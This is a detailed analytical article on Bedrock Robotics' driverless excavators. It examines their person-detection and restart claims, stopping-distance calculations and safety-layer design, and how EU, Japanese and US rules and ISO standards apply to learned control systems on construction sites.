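On 17 August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, announced that its excavators were digging on American construction sites with nobody in the cab. Unlike the Wilpinjong dozer and the Australian mine trucks, these machines run on an end-to-end model. They also work without physical barriers around them. The company says they don't need any because the excavator stops by itself when a person comes too close, which would make detection a substitute for the fences used in factories.

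### Three sites and a year of supervised digging

Former engineers from Waymo, the robotaxi company, founded Bedrock in 2024. Its product is a kit of sensors and computers for ordinary excavators. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists the first three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, an earthworks site of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a job of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. Those volumes are for the whole projects, and The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* points out that Bedrock has not yet established how much of the earth its own machines have moved.

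The excavators clear ground, dig soil from high areas to fill low ones, and make the first rough cuts for foundations. These are sensible first jobs because few people have a reason to stand near the bucket while a machine digs out a large open area. In late August, all the machines were new, and Bedrock had fitted them out and tested them at its headquarters. Kevin Peterson, the chief technology officer, told Oitzman that contractors' own machines should follow by the end of the year.

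In February the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, described the sensors as eight cameras, lidar and satellite positioning, mounted along a rack on the cab roof. Once a site manager has set the plan, a model trained on the example of experienced operators turns the sensor data into movement. Dan Green, a project manager at Sundt, says in ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* that the system combines what several operators know.

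Bedrock says its training covers tens of thousands of hours in the field. Skilled operators are good examples to learn digging from, but recordings of them probably contain few dangerous moments because they are skilled. If a worker crouched within reach of the arm once in every thousand hours, 30,000 hours of recordings would contain 30 examples, and in some of those the operator may not have noticed the worker.

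Before removing operators from the cabs, Bedrock tested its machines on active sites for a year under human supervision. The largest test was at a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, Arizona, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*. Excavators of 20 to 80 tons loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of soil and rock (about 50,000 cubic metres) into trucks with human drivers. That is far more digging than in any of the ETH Zurich trials, and it shows that the system can keep up a repetitive job. The number of times a supervisor had to step in is not public. It would be the year's most useful safety figure, because each intervention points to a problem that might have gone uncorrected with nobody in the cab.

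In February, Peterson said the company was still validating collision avoidance, and the machines still needed a supervisor. Six months later, they were digging without an operator. That may have been enough time for the validation, but Bedrock hasn't published the results.

People still help the machines remotely. Peterson says the system checks whether it is making progress and "it'll call home if it gets stuck". *Autonomous excavators are digging with empty cabs* (Knutsson, 2026) covered the Texas and Nevada sites for Fox News on 6 September, and The Rundown reports that a Bedrock spokesperson told Fox that remote intervention is rare. Rare calls are good for productivity but are weaker evidence of safety, because a machine can make normal progress towards somebody it hasn't detected, as the programmed dozer at Wilpinjong did before it hit the excavator.

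By late October, Bedrock had raised another $600 million and signed customers in several more states (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*). One of these customers, the Arizona contractor Haydon, uses the system on a remote site in Texas and plans to test it on trenches. Trench work is much harder to do without barriers, since crews lay pipe within reach of the bucket.

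### What Bedrock claims and what it has not published

Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* has the clearest version of the claims about barriers and stopping. The Rundown adds the claim about restarting. Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, made the claims about blind spots, conditions and faults to Construction Dive.

| Bedrock's claim | Detail that is not public |
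|---|---|
| The excavators need no "operational barriers" to work safely | Whether a geofence or exclusion zone is still in use |
| They stop if a person or "unauthorized object" gets too close | The distance, and how often the system misses someone |
| They stay still until the area clears, then resume without a human restart | How the software decides that the area is clear |
| A 360-degree view removes an operator's blind spots | How close to the machine the view begins |
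| They work by themselves only in approved conditions | Which conditions, and who approves them |
| They stop if the system detects a fault | Which faults it can detect |

The word "unauthorized" matters because an excavator that loads trucks has to let them come within reach. Its software must distinguish permitted trucks from everything else, and if a driver climbs out of one, it must immediately recognize the driver as a person.

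Bedrock's safety argument also seems to have shifted. ENR reported that during the supervised tests, Sofman pointed to geofencing as a way to prevent contact between the machines and people on site. By August, Bedrock was emphasizing machines that work in normal site conditions and stop for people. Bedrock may still use geofencing, which is compatible with the later argument because a geofence is not a physical barrier.

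Bedrock also hasn't published its hours without an operator, its near misses or any outside assessment of the stop. The tens of thousands of hours it cites can't be used as the total without an operator, because Bedrock was already citing them when it announced its first machines without operators. One excavator working 12 hours every day from 17 August to early December would have run for about 1,300 hours, and Sofman says night work is still to come. Even a fleet of ten would have run for far too few hours for an absence of deaths to be much evidence of safety.

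The company evidently knows which standards apply to this kind of problem. In its advertisement for a *Safety Engineer*, it asks for knowledge of the functional safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 and the factory robot standard ISO 10218. It also warns that the system will work close to people and lists certification among the duties. The advertisement shows what the company intends to do, but it isn't evidence that the system has been certified.

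Waymo's safety record can't show that Bedrock's excavators are safe. Construction Dive cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers, and the people who came to Bedrock from Waymo probably brought good testing habits with them. However, a car is meant to avoid contact, while an excavator has to dig into the ground and swing its load over a work area.

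### The separation distance around a swinging bucket

"Too close" has a definite meaning in machinery safety. The machine has to start stopping while the person is still far enough away that the two cannot meet before it stands still. Engineers add up the distances involved:

$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_s) + v_m t_r + d_s + E$$

The first term is the distance a person walks towards the machine before it stops. The walking speed $v_p$ is usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and the stopping time is the reaction time $t_r$ plus the braking time $t_s$.

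The second term is the distance the machine travels at full speed $v_m$ while the camera takes a picture, the software finds the person in it, and the hydraulic oil responds. The third term, $d_s$, is the distance it travels while braking. The last term, $E$, allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the machine.

For a common excavator turning 11 times a minute with the bucket 9 metres out, $v_m$ is about 10 metres per second. Assume a reaction time of half a second and a position error of half a metre. The braking time depends on the load:

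$$t_s = \frac{I\omega}{\tau}$$

Here ω is the turning speed in radians per second and τ is the braking torque, roughly 75 kilonewton-metres in this class of machine. *I* is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the turning parts resist a change of speed. For the 22-tonne excavator in the earlier tipping example, with its arm out and a full bucket, *I* is roughly 225,000 kilogram square metres. With these values, the swing takes about 3.5 seconds to stop.

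| Distance in metres | Full swing speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Bucket travel before braking | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Bucket travel while braking | 17.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Position error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 5 |

At full speed the bucket needs about 30 metres of clear space ahead of it, measured along its curved path. The circle is only 57 metres around, so anyone inside it is within about 28 metres of the bucket in at least one direction. No place within reach is safe at that speed, so the excavator has to stop before anyone enters the circle.

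A person walking in from outside covers 6.3 metres while the machine stops, so the stop must begin when that person is about 16 metres from the centre of the excavator (9 metres of reach, 6.3 of walking and 0.5 of error). That is three times the 5-metre range Balfour Beatty asks for in its detection cameras, which assist an operator. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 9 or 10 metres more than the walker in the same time.

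If this excavator turns only 90 degrees, as in an ordinary loading swing, and has to brake for the second half, it would reach about 60% of full speed and the radius would shrink to about 14 metres. Slowing down helps more than any other measure because braking distance falls with the square of speed. Cutting the software's reaction time from 0.5 seconds to 0.2 would save only about 3.6 of the 30 metres.

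Bedrock's stop may well meet these distances, since its cameras and lidar can presumably detect things well beyond 16 metres. But a buyer can't check this without knowing the trigger distance, the reaction time and the stopping time with a full bucket. A contractor could measure all three in an afternoon with a mannequin on a trolley.

### When a machine may restart by itself

Under machinery safety practice, a machine may restart automatically if the sensor that stopped it keeps monitoring the entire area where the machine could hurt someone. Such a machine doesn't need a reset button like the one outside a factory robot's gate.

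When a light curtain covers an opening just large enough for a hand, the machine may start again once the hand comes out and the curtain is clear, because nobody can be inside. But a worker can walk through a curtain across a doorway and stand next to the machine after the curtain has cleared. A doorway therefore needs a reset button, placed outside the danger area where the person pressing it can check that everybody has left.

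So Bedrock's automatic restart is acceptable if its sensors cover all the ground within the excavator's reach, including the ground right beside it. A 360-degree view doesn't guarantee that, because the excavator's own body can block a camera's view of the ground nearby.

Suppose the roof sensors sit 3.2 metres above the ground, and the rear edge of the body is 2.2 metres high and 2.5 metres behind them. These figures are plausible for a 22-tonne machine, but they are not Bedrock's. The line of sight over that edge drops 1 metre for every 2.5 metres of horizontal distance, so the sensors can't see any part of a 1.75-metre-tall person standing within about 1.1 metres of the counterweight. If the person crouches so that the top of their helmet is 1 metre above the ground, they are completely hidden within 3 metres.

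In one possible accident, a mechanic walks up from behind to look at an oil leak. The excavator detects the mechanic and correctly stops, which probably persuades the mechanic that it is safe to approach. The mechanic then crouches 2 metres behind the counterweight and drops out of view. If the software treats "nobody visible" as "area clear", the excavator resumes work. If its next move is to reverse at 1.5 metres per second, it reaches the mechanic in just over a second.

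The programmed mine trucks restarted in a similar way, moving off as two operators came to board them. With a learned model, there may not even be a written rule for "clear" that an engineer can check.

Even a very good system would occasionally make this mistake. If an excavator stops for people 20 times a shift and wrongly classifies the area as clear after one stop in a thousand, it would restart with somebody nearby about once every 50 shifts. With ten machines, this would happen about once every five shifts. Most of those people would not be hurt, but a site would not accept the same record from a human operator.

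Requiring a human to approve each restart works only if that person can see more than the software can. A remote supervisor looking through the same eight cameras has the same blind spot behind the counterweight. Somebody on the ground can walk round the machine, but at two minutes a time, 20 stops would take up 40 minutes of a shift, which would explain why Bedrock prefers an automatic restart.

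Cheaper remedies exist. The software could track each person who comes close and keep the machine stopped until it detects that person leaving, so that it would no longer treat someone hidden behind the counterweight as gone. Cameras low on the rear of the machine would remove this blind spot. A horn and a few seconds' delay before the machine moves would give people time to get clear, and a hold switch like the one suggested for the mine trucks would protect a mechanic. Bedrock may already do some of this.

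### A trenching excavator with eight safeguards

A 2023 study by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, describes an older design, a kit from an unnamed American start-up founded in 2016. Contractors had used it to dig trenches for solar and wind farms and for pipelines. An operator sets the line of the trench and starts the machine, which can then dig by itself. The operator can take over at any time, from the cab or remotely.

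EU-OSHA lists eight safety measures: a video feed, a proximity radar, alarms, status lights, a geofence, physical barriers along the geofence, and both wired and wireless emergency stops. The start-up had also trained software on more than 1.7 million examples of pedestrians. When the software detects a pedestrian, the excavator pauses until it is safe to resume. The case study doesn't make clear whether the software or the operator decides when that is.

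Detection took "less than one second". A one-second reaction time increases the clear space in the earlier example from 30 metres to 36. A barrier placed outside the arm's reach, with enough room for the machine to stop, does not depend on how fast the software is.

The start-up layered its safeguards so that others would still work if one failed. EU-OSHA likewise concludes that measures beyond the AI prevent overreliance on a single system. The company also trained everyone on the site, because workers need to know that a geofence exists to respect it.

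The case study is inconsistent about barriers, though. It lists them among the eight measures, but elsewhere it describes customers' distrust of excavators that work "without a visible barrier" and have only the digital one. Perhaps only some sites put up barriers.

It also reports that the company knew of no accidents. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is up to five interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each with people at the company, with no figure for hours worked. It can't show that eight safeguards are safer than one automatic stop. The better reason to prefer the layered design is that its parts fail in different ways. Fog that blocks a camera's view has no effect on a fence, and a worker who climbs the fence can still set off the radar.

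### Barriers against sensing

The best argument for Bedrock's approach is that ordinary excavators also work without fences, and their operators get tired and can't see the ground behind the counterweight. Sensors monitor the area continuously, and because they move with the machine, they leave no gap like the one in the earth bank at Wilpinjong.

Barriers are also a nuisance on a site that changes every day. A circular fence 16 metres from the centre of an excavator is about 100 metres long, and the crew would have to move it whenever the machine moved on. Trucks need a gap to drive through, and people can use the gap too. A crew that has to move the fence six times a shift will eventually stop moving it.

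However, the comparison with a crewed excavator leaves out how workers on foot coordinate with the operator. They catch the operator's eye, wait for the bucket to come down, and walk in after a nod. With no operator in the cab, a worker near a Bedrock excavator needs another way to know that it has detected them and will stay still. The status lights in the EU-OSHA case are at least a start, but the published descriptions of Bedrock's safety functions mention no such signal.

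A barrier also reduces the number of people the system has to detect. Suppose 50 people a day walk towards an excavator and the system misses one in a thousand, which is one miss every 20 days. If a fence turns away 95% of them, and the detector does no worse with the rest, there is one miss every 400 days. A fence is an inexpensive way to get that twentyfold improvement, and improving a trained detector by as much could take years.

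Dust strengthens the case for the fence, since it can hide a worker for seconds at a time.

For the work Bedrock does now, on a site of several million cubic yards, the contractor could fence or bank off the whole digging area once, with a controlled entrance for trucks, instead of fencing each excavator. The automatic stop would then be needed only for the few people who got inside. This compromise gives up some of the convenience Bedrock is selling, but a careful contractor should ask for it while the detection rates are unpublished. It wouldn't work in a trench, because the pipe layers have to be inside the barrier. There the excavator would have to stop whenever they came within reach, or move so slowly that it could always stop in time.

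### A safety layer around a learned model

Sofman told Construction Dive that Bedrock's sensors "and machine learning models are designed with safety in mind". This leaves open whether the model that digs also issues the command to stop, or a separate system does. If one network does both, a single error can make it fail to detect a person and move the bucket towards them.

A safety layer would break that link. It would use its own sensors to measure the swing speed, the arm's reach and the position of the nearest person, calculate the required separation distance many times a second, and slow or block the model's commands to maintain it. Crewed excavators already have a cut-off lever beside the seat that disables the joysticks, and a computer could operate a valve that does the same.

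For the example excavator, the layer might limit the swing to a quarter of full speed when anybody comes within 16 metres, and stop it when they come within 12. These rules fit on one page and stay the same when Bedrock retrains the model. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* advertises capabilities that "improve continuously", and without a separate layer, each update could change how the excavator behaves around people.

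The safety layer and the model together should miss fewer people than either alone, because either can stop the machine. The layer may perceive less than the model. A large network trained on data from eight cameras could recognise a half-hidden worker where a simple radar registers only clutter. But the layer can only restrict movement, so it cannot prevent the model from stopping for someone the layer has missed. The drawback of using both is that the machine stops more often.

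Some parts of the layer are much easier to build than others. A limit on swing speed needs only a sensor on the turning ring and a valve, and engineers could give it a conventional reliability rating. Detecting people is harder to rate. The performance levels in ISO 13849 are based on dangerous failures of the safety system, such as a broken wire or a stuck valve. A camera that works perfectly but misses a person in a muddy jacket hasn't failed in that sense, so the electronics could get a good rating even if the system detects people poorly.

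The layer must also run on the machine itself, because a protective stop can't wait for a phone signal. The Association for Advancing Automation describes a mixture of on-board and cloud computing. It would be reasonable to use the cloud for sending recordings for training or asking a remote person for help.

Trucks are the most awkward case because a layer that stops for every object would halt the excavator whenever a truck pulled up to be loaded. The layer therefore needs an exception for trucks, which could apply in a marked loading bay, with the bucket kept above the truck's body and away from its cab. If the driver's door opened, a switch on it could cancel the exception by radio and stop the excavator before the driver reached the ground. This needs no image recognition, but every truck on the site would have to carry the switch, including those that come for a single load.

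## What the rules require in the European Union, Japan and the United States

Bedrock has not published how close a person must come before its excavators stop, or how often they fail to detect someone. Whether a company has to determine these figures and show them to anyone depends on the country. The European Union requires manufacturers to assess a machine before anyone sells or uses it. Japan's government rules require people to be kept away from the machine. The United States has no standard written for driverless construction machines and relies mainly on a general duty on employers.

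### The European Machinery Regulation

The main European Union law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The law's introductory recitals, printed in *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), give construction sites as an example of the "unstructured environments" in which newer machines can work.

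The regulation covers the product and requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, write technical documentation and attach the CE mark. Each country can still make its own rules to protect the people who work with the machine, so the CE mark doesn't determine whether a contractor may put a ground crew beside the machine.

Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery either to travel and work inside a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or to carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may require both. European law therefore allows an excavator to work without barriers, provided the manufacturer shows that detection makes it safe.

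The machine also needs a supervisory function where relevant. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, the remote supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop or restart it. Annex III requires that the supervisor be able to see the machine and its work area, directly or on a screen, before restarting it. A supervisor who relies on roof cameras could still miss a mechanic crouching behind the counterweight. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving it commands.

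Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A geofence in a separate safety layer could enforce that limit.

National authorities in the European Union can ask for a machine's source code if they need it to check compliance. The EU defines source code as software in a programming language that is "understandable to humans". This definition fits the hand-written program in a driverless mine truck well. In a learned control policy, however, the readable code may be a few hundred lines of arithmetic, while the behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers that no inspector can read, so an authority would learn more from the test results.

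### Whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, products in six higher-risk categories must be assessed by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national government has approved for this work. One category covers safety components that rely on machine learning, with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour, and are used for "ensuring safety functions". Another covers machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body assesses only those systems.

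The phrase "ensuring safety functions" excludes much of the software in an excavator that uses machine learning. Filling a bucket isn't a safety function, so a digging policy like ETH Zurich's would not need outside assessment on this ground, even if it kept learning on site. A network that recognises a person and triggers the protective stop does ensure a safety function.

Developers commonly train such a network and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes once the machine is at work. A frozen network doesn't evolve in the everyday sense, but the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the term and thinks it covers much more than many engineers would assume.

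The best argument for excluding frozen networks is the wording, because lawmakers could have written just "machine learning" if they had wanted to cover every trained network. The recitals also describe machines that learn new actions, and call for manufacturers to consider the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour.

The purpose of the outside assessment, however, suggests that it should cover frozen person detectors too. The regulation lets the European Commission add a category to the compulsory list if it presents a serious risk and either harmonised standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment leave some uncertainty. (Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply.) A frozen person detector fits both conditions. Freezing it makes its behaviour repeatable, which helps testers, but a detector that misses a worker in muddy overalls will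 miss that worker again in the same conditions.

The rule's wording seems to favour the manufacturer, but its purpose favours an outside assessment. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer that skips the assessment risks having to withdraw the machine. A safer course is to build the protective stop without a trained network, for instance with radar that stops the machine for any object.

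Bedrock advertises capabilities that improve continuously, and a detector retrained every month is closer to self-evolving than a fixed one. Under the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer already foresees, so the manufacturer has to assess a network that doesn't exist yet. It could commit in advance to tests that every new version must pass, including all the tests that earlier versions passed.

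### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's AI Act originally applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation, so a person detector in an excavator could have needed to satisfy both. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes this change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

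The detailed duties for high-risk AI will move into the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add them to Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as the reporting of serious incidents. The Machinery Regulation will apply without these duties for roughly 18 months from January 2027. EUROGIP notes that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. But manufacturers will have less guidance on how to meet those requirements with a trained network.

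The new duties will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. For machinery, the AI must be a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the product must need outside assessment because of risks to health and safety. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether these duties apply. If a person detector with a frozen model falls outside the categories that require outside assessment, and nothing else triggers an assessment, the high-risk duties probably do not apply to it either.

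The two laws also define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it must be designed or intended for a safety function, and the machine must be able to work without it. A digging policy meets neither condition. Under the amended AI Act, software also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, even when its purpose is automation. A digging policy meets this test because a failure could swing the bucket into someone. The same policy could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but ordinary control software under the Machinery Regulation.

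### Japan's people-free zone

In March 2024, Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, published *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* ("Safety rules for autonomous construction"). The rules are standard measures for contractors and developers to consult, not a law, and a contractor may replace a measure with another that reduces the risk equally. The contractor has the primary responsibility for safety on the site.

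The rules divide a site into three kinds of zone.

| Zone | Who may be there | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People-free zone (無人エリア) | Driverless machines | In principle no workers or crewed machines |
| Restricted zone (立入制限エリア) | In principle nobody | Large enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly |
| Crewed zone (有人エリア) | Workers and crewed machines | In principle no driverless machines |

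The restricted zone is a margin around the people-free zone. The contractor can leave it out if a strong barrier or the terrain prevents a machine from getting through. Crewed trucks may enter a transfer area on the boundary to load or unload, but their drivers must stay in the cab and nobody may enter on foot. That rule would avoid the problem of a driver climbing out beside a Bedrock excavator, as long as drivers obey it.

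Every driverless machine needs an emergency stop. It normally also needs lights that show its state, unless people physically can't enter its zone. If it loses contact with its control system, it must stop, and someone must check the surroundings before releasing it. Starting the engine must not start the machine moving. The rules only recommend that contractors consider whether the machine needs to detect people. This makes sense if the zones keep people out, since the detector is then a backup.

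Before the rules existed, each contractor explained its safety measures separately to the local labour standards office and got the office's consent, according to MLIT's *建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について*. The ministry's example was Naruse Dam, built by the contractor Kajima. MLIT's *本年度の取り組みについて* lists the dam's main embankment work among the four government projects chosen to try out the new rules.

*建設機械施工の自動化・遠隔化技術の普及による施工のオートメーション化に向けた取組*, by ministry officials 松沢 and 中根, summarises the answers from the four projects. Barricades separated the zones, and machines stopped when communications failed. The machines also carried laser scanners, lidar or worker tags to detect people, although the rules didn't require it. After the trials, the ministry issued version 2.0, which adds a risk assessment by the manufacturer at the design stage. The manufacturer also has to tell the contractor about any risks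 that remain.

The number of Japanese government projects with autonomous machines rose from four in the 2024 financial year to nine in 2025, including some still planned in March 2026. MLIT's *自動施工の取組について* reports no serious accidents on them. On a road project in western Japan, an autonomous roller compacted soil in a physically marked zone 150 metres long and 35 metres wide. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't include operating hours, and because people were kept out, it is stronger evidence about separation than about the software. Industry representatives say Japan's autonomous machines are mainly programmed, so the record is also weak evidence about learned policies.

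### Mixed sites and moving zones

MLIT's rules do not cover driverless machines and people sharing the same space, which the ministry lists as a subject for future study. On 29 June 2026, an expert panel at the labour ministry (MHLW) published an interim report, *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ*, as a basis for possible changes to workplace safety law.

The panel wants stricter measures wherever people and driverless machines mix. A contractor couldn't avoid these measures by defining a zone as "5 metres around the machine", because a zone has to stay in one place for a period such as a working day. An excavator like Bedrock's would therefore count as working among people unless the contractor also controlled a fixed area around it.

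The panel doesn't treat every fixed zone as equally safe either. It describes the risk as a product:

$$R = P_{\text{entry}} \times P_{\text{harm}} \times S$$

Here $P_{\text{entry}}$ is the chance that someone gets into the zone or a machine gets out, $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the chance that this leads to an accident, and *S* is the accident's severity. The chance of entry depends on both the surroundings and the barrier. Suppose a fence lets through one in 20 people who try to enter. On a mountain where someone tries once a month, a person gets in about once every 20 months. On a street with 50 attempts a day, the same fence lets in two or three people a day.

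The panel thinks a third party should check the zone's reliability if a contractor wants to use it as the only protection. This is stricter than MLIT's rules, which leave that judgement to the contractor.

The panel would also let one person monitor several autonomous machines. If that person took remote control of one, someone else would have to watch the others, or they would have to stop. At Wilpinjong, the trainee was looking for a fault in one programmed dozer when another reversed into the excavator. Such a rule could have prevented the collision if it also covered a supervisor busy diagnosing a fault.

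Japan's construction equipment manufacturers told the panel that a machine can't fully prevent contact by itself, and that contractors have to keep people out. The manufacturers have an interest in passing responsibility to contractors, but the engineering supports their claim. The contractors' federation complained that it is unclear who is liable when a driverless machine moves unexpectedly and causes damage.

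### The general duty clause in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for driverless construction machines, but some of its ordinary construction standards still apply. An earthmoving machine with a blocked rear view may back up only with a reversing alarm or a signaller. Workers may not stand under a load that digging equipment is handling. When digging gets close to a buried utility line, the crew must find the line's exact location. These rules don't require the machine to recognise a person or stop for one.

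Other rules are hard to apply when nobody is in the cab. For example, employers may let only people with suitable training or experience operate machinery. If a site manager sets the digging plan on a tablet and a machine-learning model moves the bucket, it isn't obvious whether the manager or the model is operating the excavator, or what training the manager needs.

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act fills some of the gap by requiring employers to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To uphold a citation, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

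A swinging bucket easily meets the first three conditions, so the dispute would be about what was feasible. OSHA could argue that barriers, a lower swing speed or a separate safety layer were practical, citing the trenching excavator with eight safeguards in EU-OSHA's 2023 case study. The employer could answer that its automatic stop already provided enough protection, and both sides would then need to know how often the stop fails to detect people.

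The general duty clause protects an employer's own employees, so it does little to bind a kit supplier whose staff work elsewhere. It also requires no advance approval, so OSHA might not examine a machine until it has hurt someone. The clause is flexible, though, and already covers machines that nobody had imagined when it was enacted in 1970.

States that run their own workplace safety programmes can set stricter rules than federal OSHA. Nevada runs its own programme, while Texas leaves private employers to federal OSHA, so Bedrock's first sites come under different regulators. California has a precedent in farming, where its safety code has required an operator at the controls of moving self-propelled equipment. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected Monarch Tractor's request to change this for driverless tractors. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it prevents the main benefit of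 automation, which is that nobody is in the cab when a machine rolls over.

Unions have pressed for a similar requirement on roads. The Teamsters backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both. The union with the most at stake on building sites is the International Union of Operating Engineers, which represents people who run excavators and cranes. Its members could lose work to driverless machines but also be spared the rollovers and trench collapses that kill operators. Its agreements with contractors can specify who crews a machine, so they could require an operator where no regulation does.

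### ISO 17757 and failures that engineers can count

None of these regimes sets a maximum rate at which a detector may miss people. Manufacturers look to technical standards for such detail. The main one is ISO 17757, which covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous earthmoving and mining machines. It starts from a risk assessment and deals with both the machine and the systems around it, such as positioning, communications and supervision. That breadth is useful because several of the programmed machines in the Australian accidents worked as designed while the arrangements around them failed.

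ISO 17757 is probably better known in mining than in construction. When the Japanese labour ministry's panel asked industry bodies about international standards for driverless construction machines, none of them mentioned it. The contractors' federation named only ISO 23725.

Manufacturers of earthmoving machinery use the ISO 19014 series for safety functions such as a stop. Engineers first decide how reliable the function has to be, based on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often people are exposed, and whether anyone could still avoid the harm. The required reliability is lower if an operator can react to a fault, so taking the operator out of the cab can raise it for controls that the manufacturer assessed years earlier.

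The engineers then estimate how often the parts will fail. For a single valve, the rate of dangerous failures that the system's own checks don't catch is roughly

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - DC}{T}$$

where *T* is the average time to a dangerous failure and *DC* is the share of those failures that the checks catch. If *T* is 100 years, or 876,000 hours, and the checks catch 90%, λ is about one in nine million per hour. That falls within performance level d, the level that factory robots have often needed.

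If people approach an excavator ten times an hour and its detector misses one approach in 1,000, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. That is 10,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. To meet that limit, the detector could miss only one approach in ten million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million test approaches without a miss. This is only a rough measure of the gap between the detector's miss rate and the failure rates in the standards, because most misses don't injure anyone and the standards don't count them as component failures.

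The detector's miss rate also varies more between sites. A valve wears out at a similar rate on any site with similar loads and temperatures, but how often a detector misses people depends on dust, clothing, posture and sun, so a rate measured in Nevada may be wrong for a British site in a wet winter.

Conventional software doesn't wear out, so the standards handle it differently from parts that do. Programmers write down what each part of the software must do, review the code and run tests that execute every line. For a trained detector, nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like. Executing every line doesn't help either, because the network does the same arithmetic on every picture, and a single photograph of an empty field may be enough to run all the code.

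### New standards for AI in safety functions

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI by how well existing functional safety methods can deal with it and by how it is used. It separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that sits outside the function and cannot interfere with it. A trained model that detects people and triggers the machine's stop belongs to the first group. A model that controls digging could belong to the second group, which is much easier to justify, if it operates behind an independent safety layer. The report gives only guidance, but a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set requirements.

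Rules specific to construction machinery will take longer. Japanese manufacturers told the labour ministry's panel that ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, is under revision and that standards for particular kinds of machine will follow. They expect this to take several years.

The EU does not yet have harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, the 2026 amendments let manufacturers of high-risk systems rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science as well if they want to avoid liability. There is already published evidence that dust can hide a person from lidar, so the manufacturer of a digging machine could hardly call that failure unforeseeable.

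### One retrofitted excavator under three regimes

Suppose a contractor buys a kit from a start-up and fits it to its 20-tonne excavator. The kit operates the valves with a learned policy and uses a frozen neural network to detect people. Four workers are laying pipe in the trench, within reach of the bucket.

In the European Union after 20 January 2027, what the rules require depends mainly on whether the contractor has made a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. To count as one, the change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

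The kit very probably counts as a substantial modification, because an excavator that moves with an empty cab creates a new hazard for the pipe layers, and the protective stop requires changes to the existing controls. Under the European Union's recitals, whoever carries out the modification must assess the converted machine before using it. Here that is the contractor, even if it never sells the excavator. The contractor doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the kit doesn't affect, but few small contractors could do the rest of the assessment alone.

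If the start-up fits the kit and supplies the converted excavator, the duty falls on the start-up instead. An original manufacturer that designed the machine for the kit, as Develon did with the Real-X, must cover the kit in its own assessment. A contractor should get written agreement on who is responsible before anyone installs the kit.

The pipe layers cannot work from behind a fence, so the assessment would have to rely on detection. It is unsettled whether the frozen network would then need outside assessment. The contractor's other duties to the crew depend on national workplace law.

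**Japan.** Under MLIT's rules, the contractor may not alter a driverless machine or its software in a way that weakens the manufacturer's protective measures, unless the manufacturer permits it. The start-up that designed the conversion would probably also count as a manufacturer and owe a risk assessment under version 2.0. The contractor still has primary responsibility for the site.

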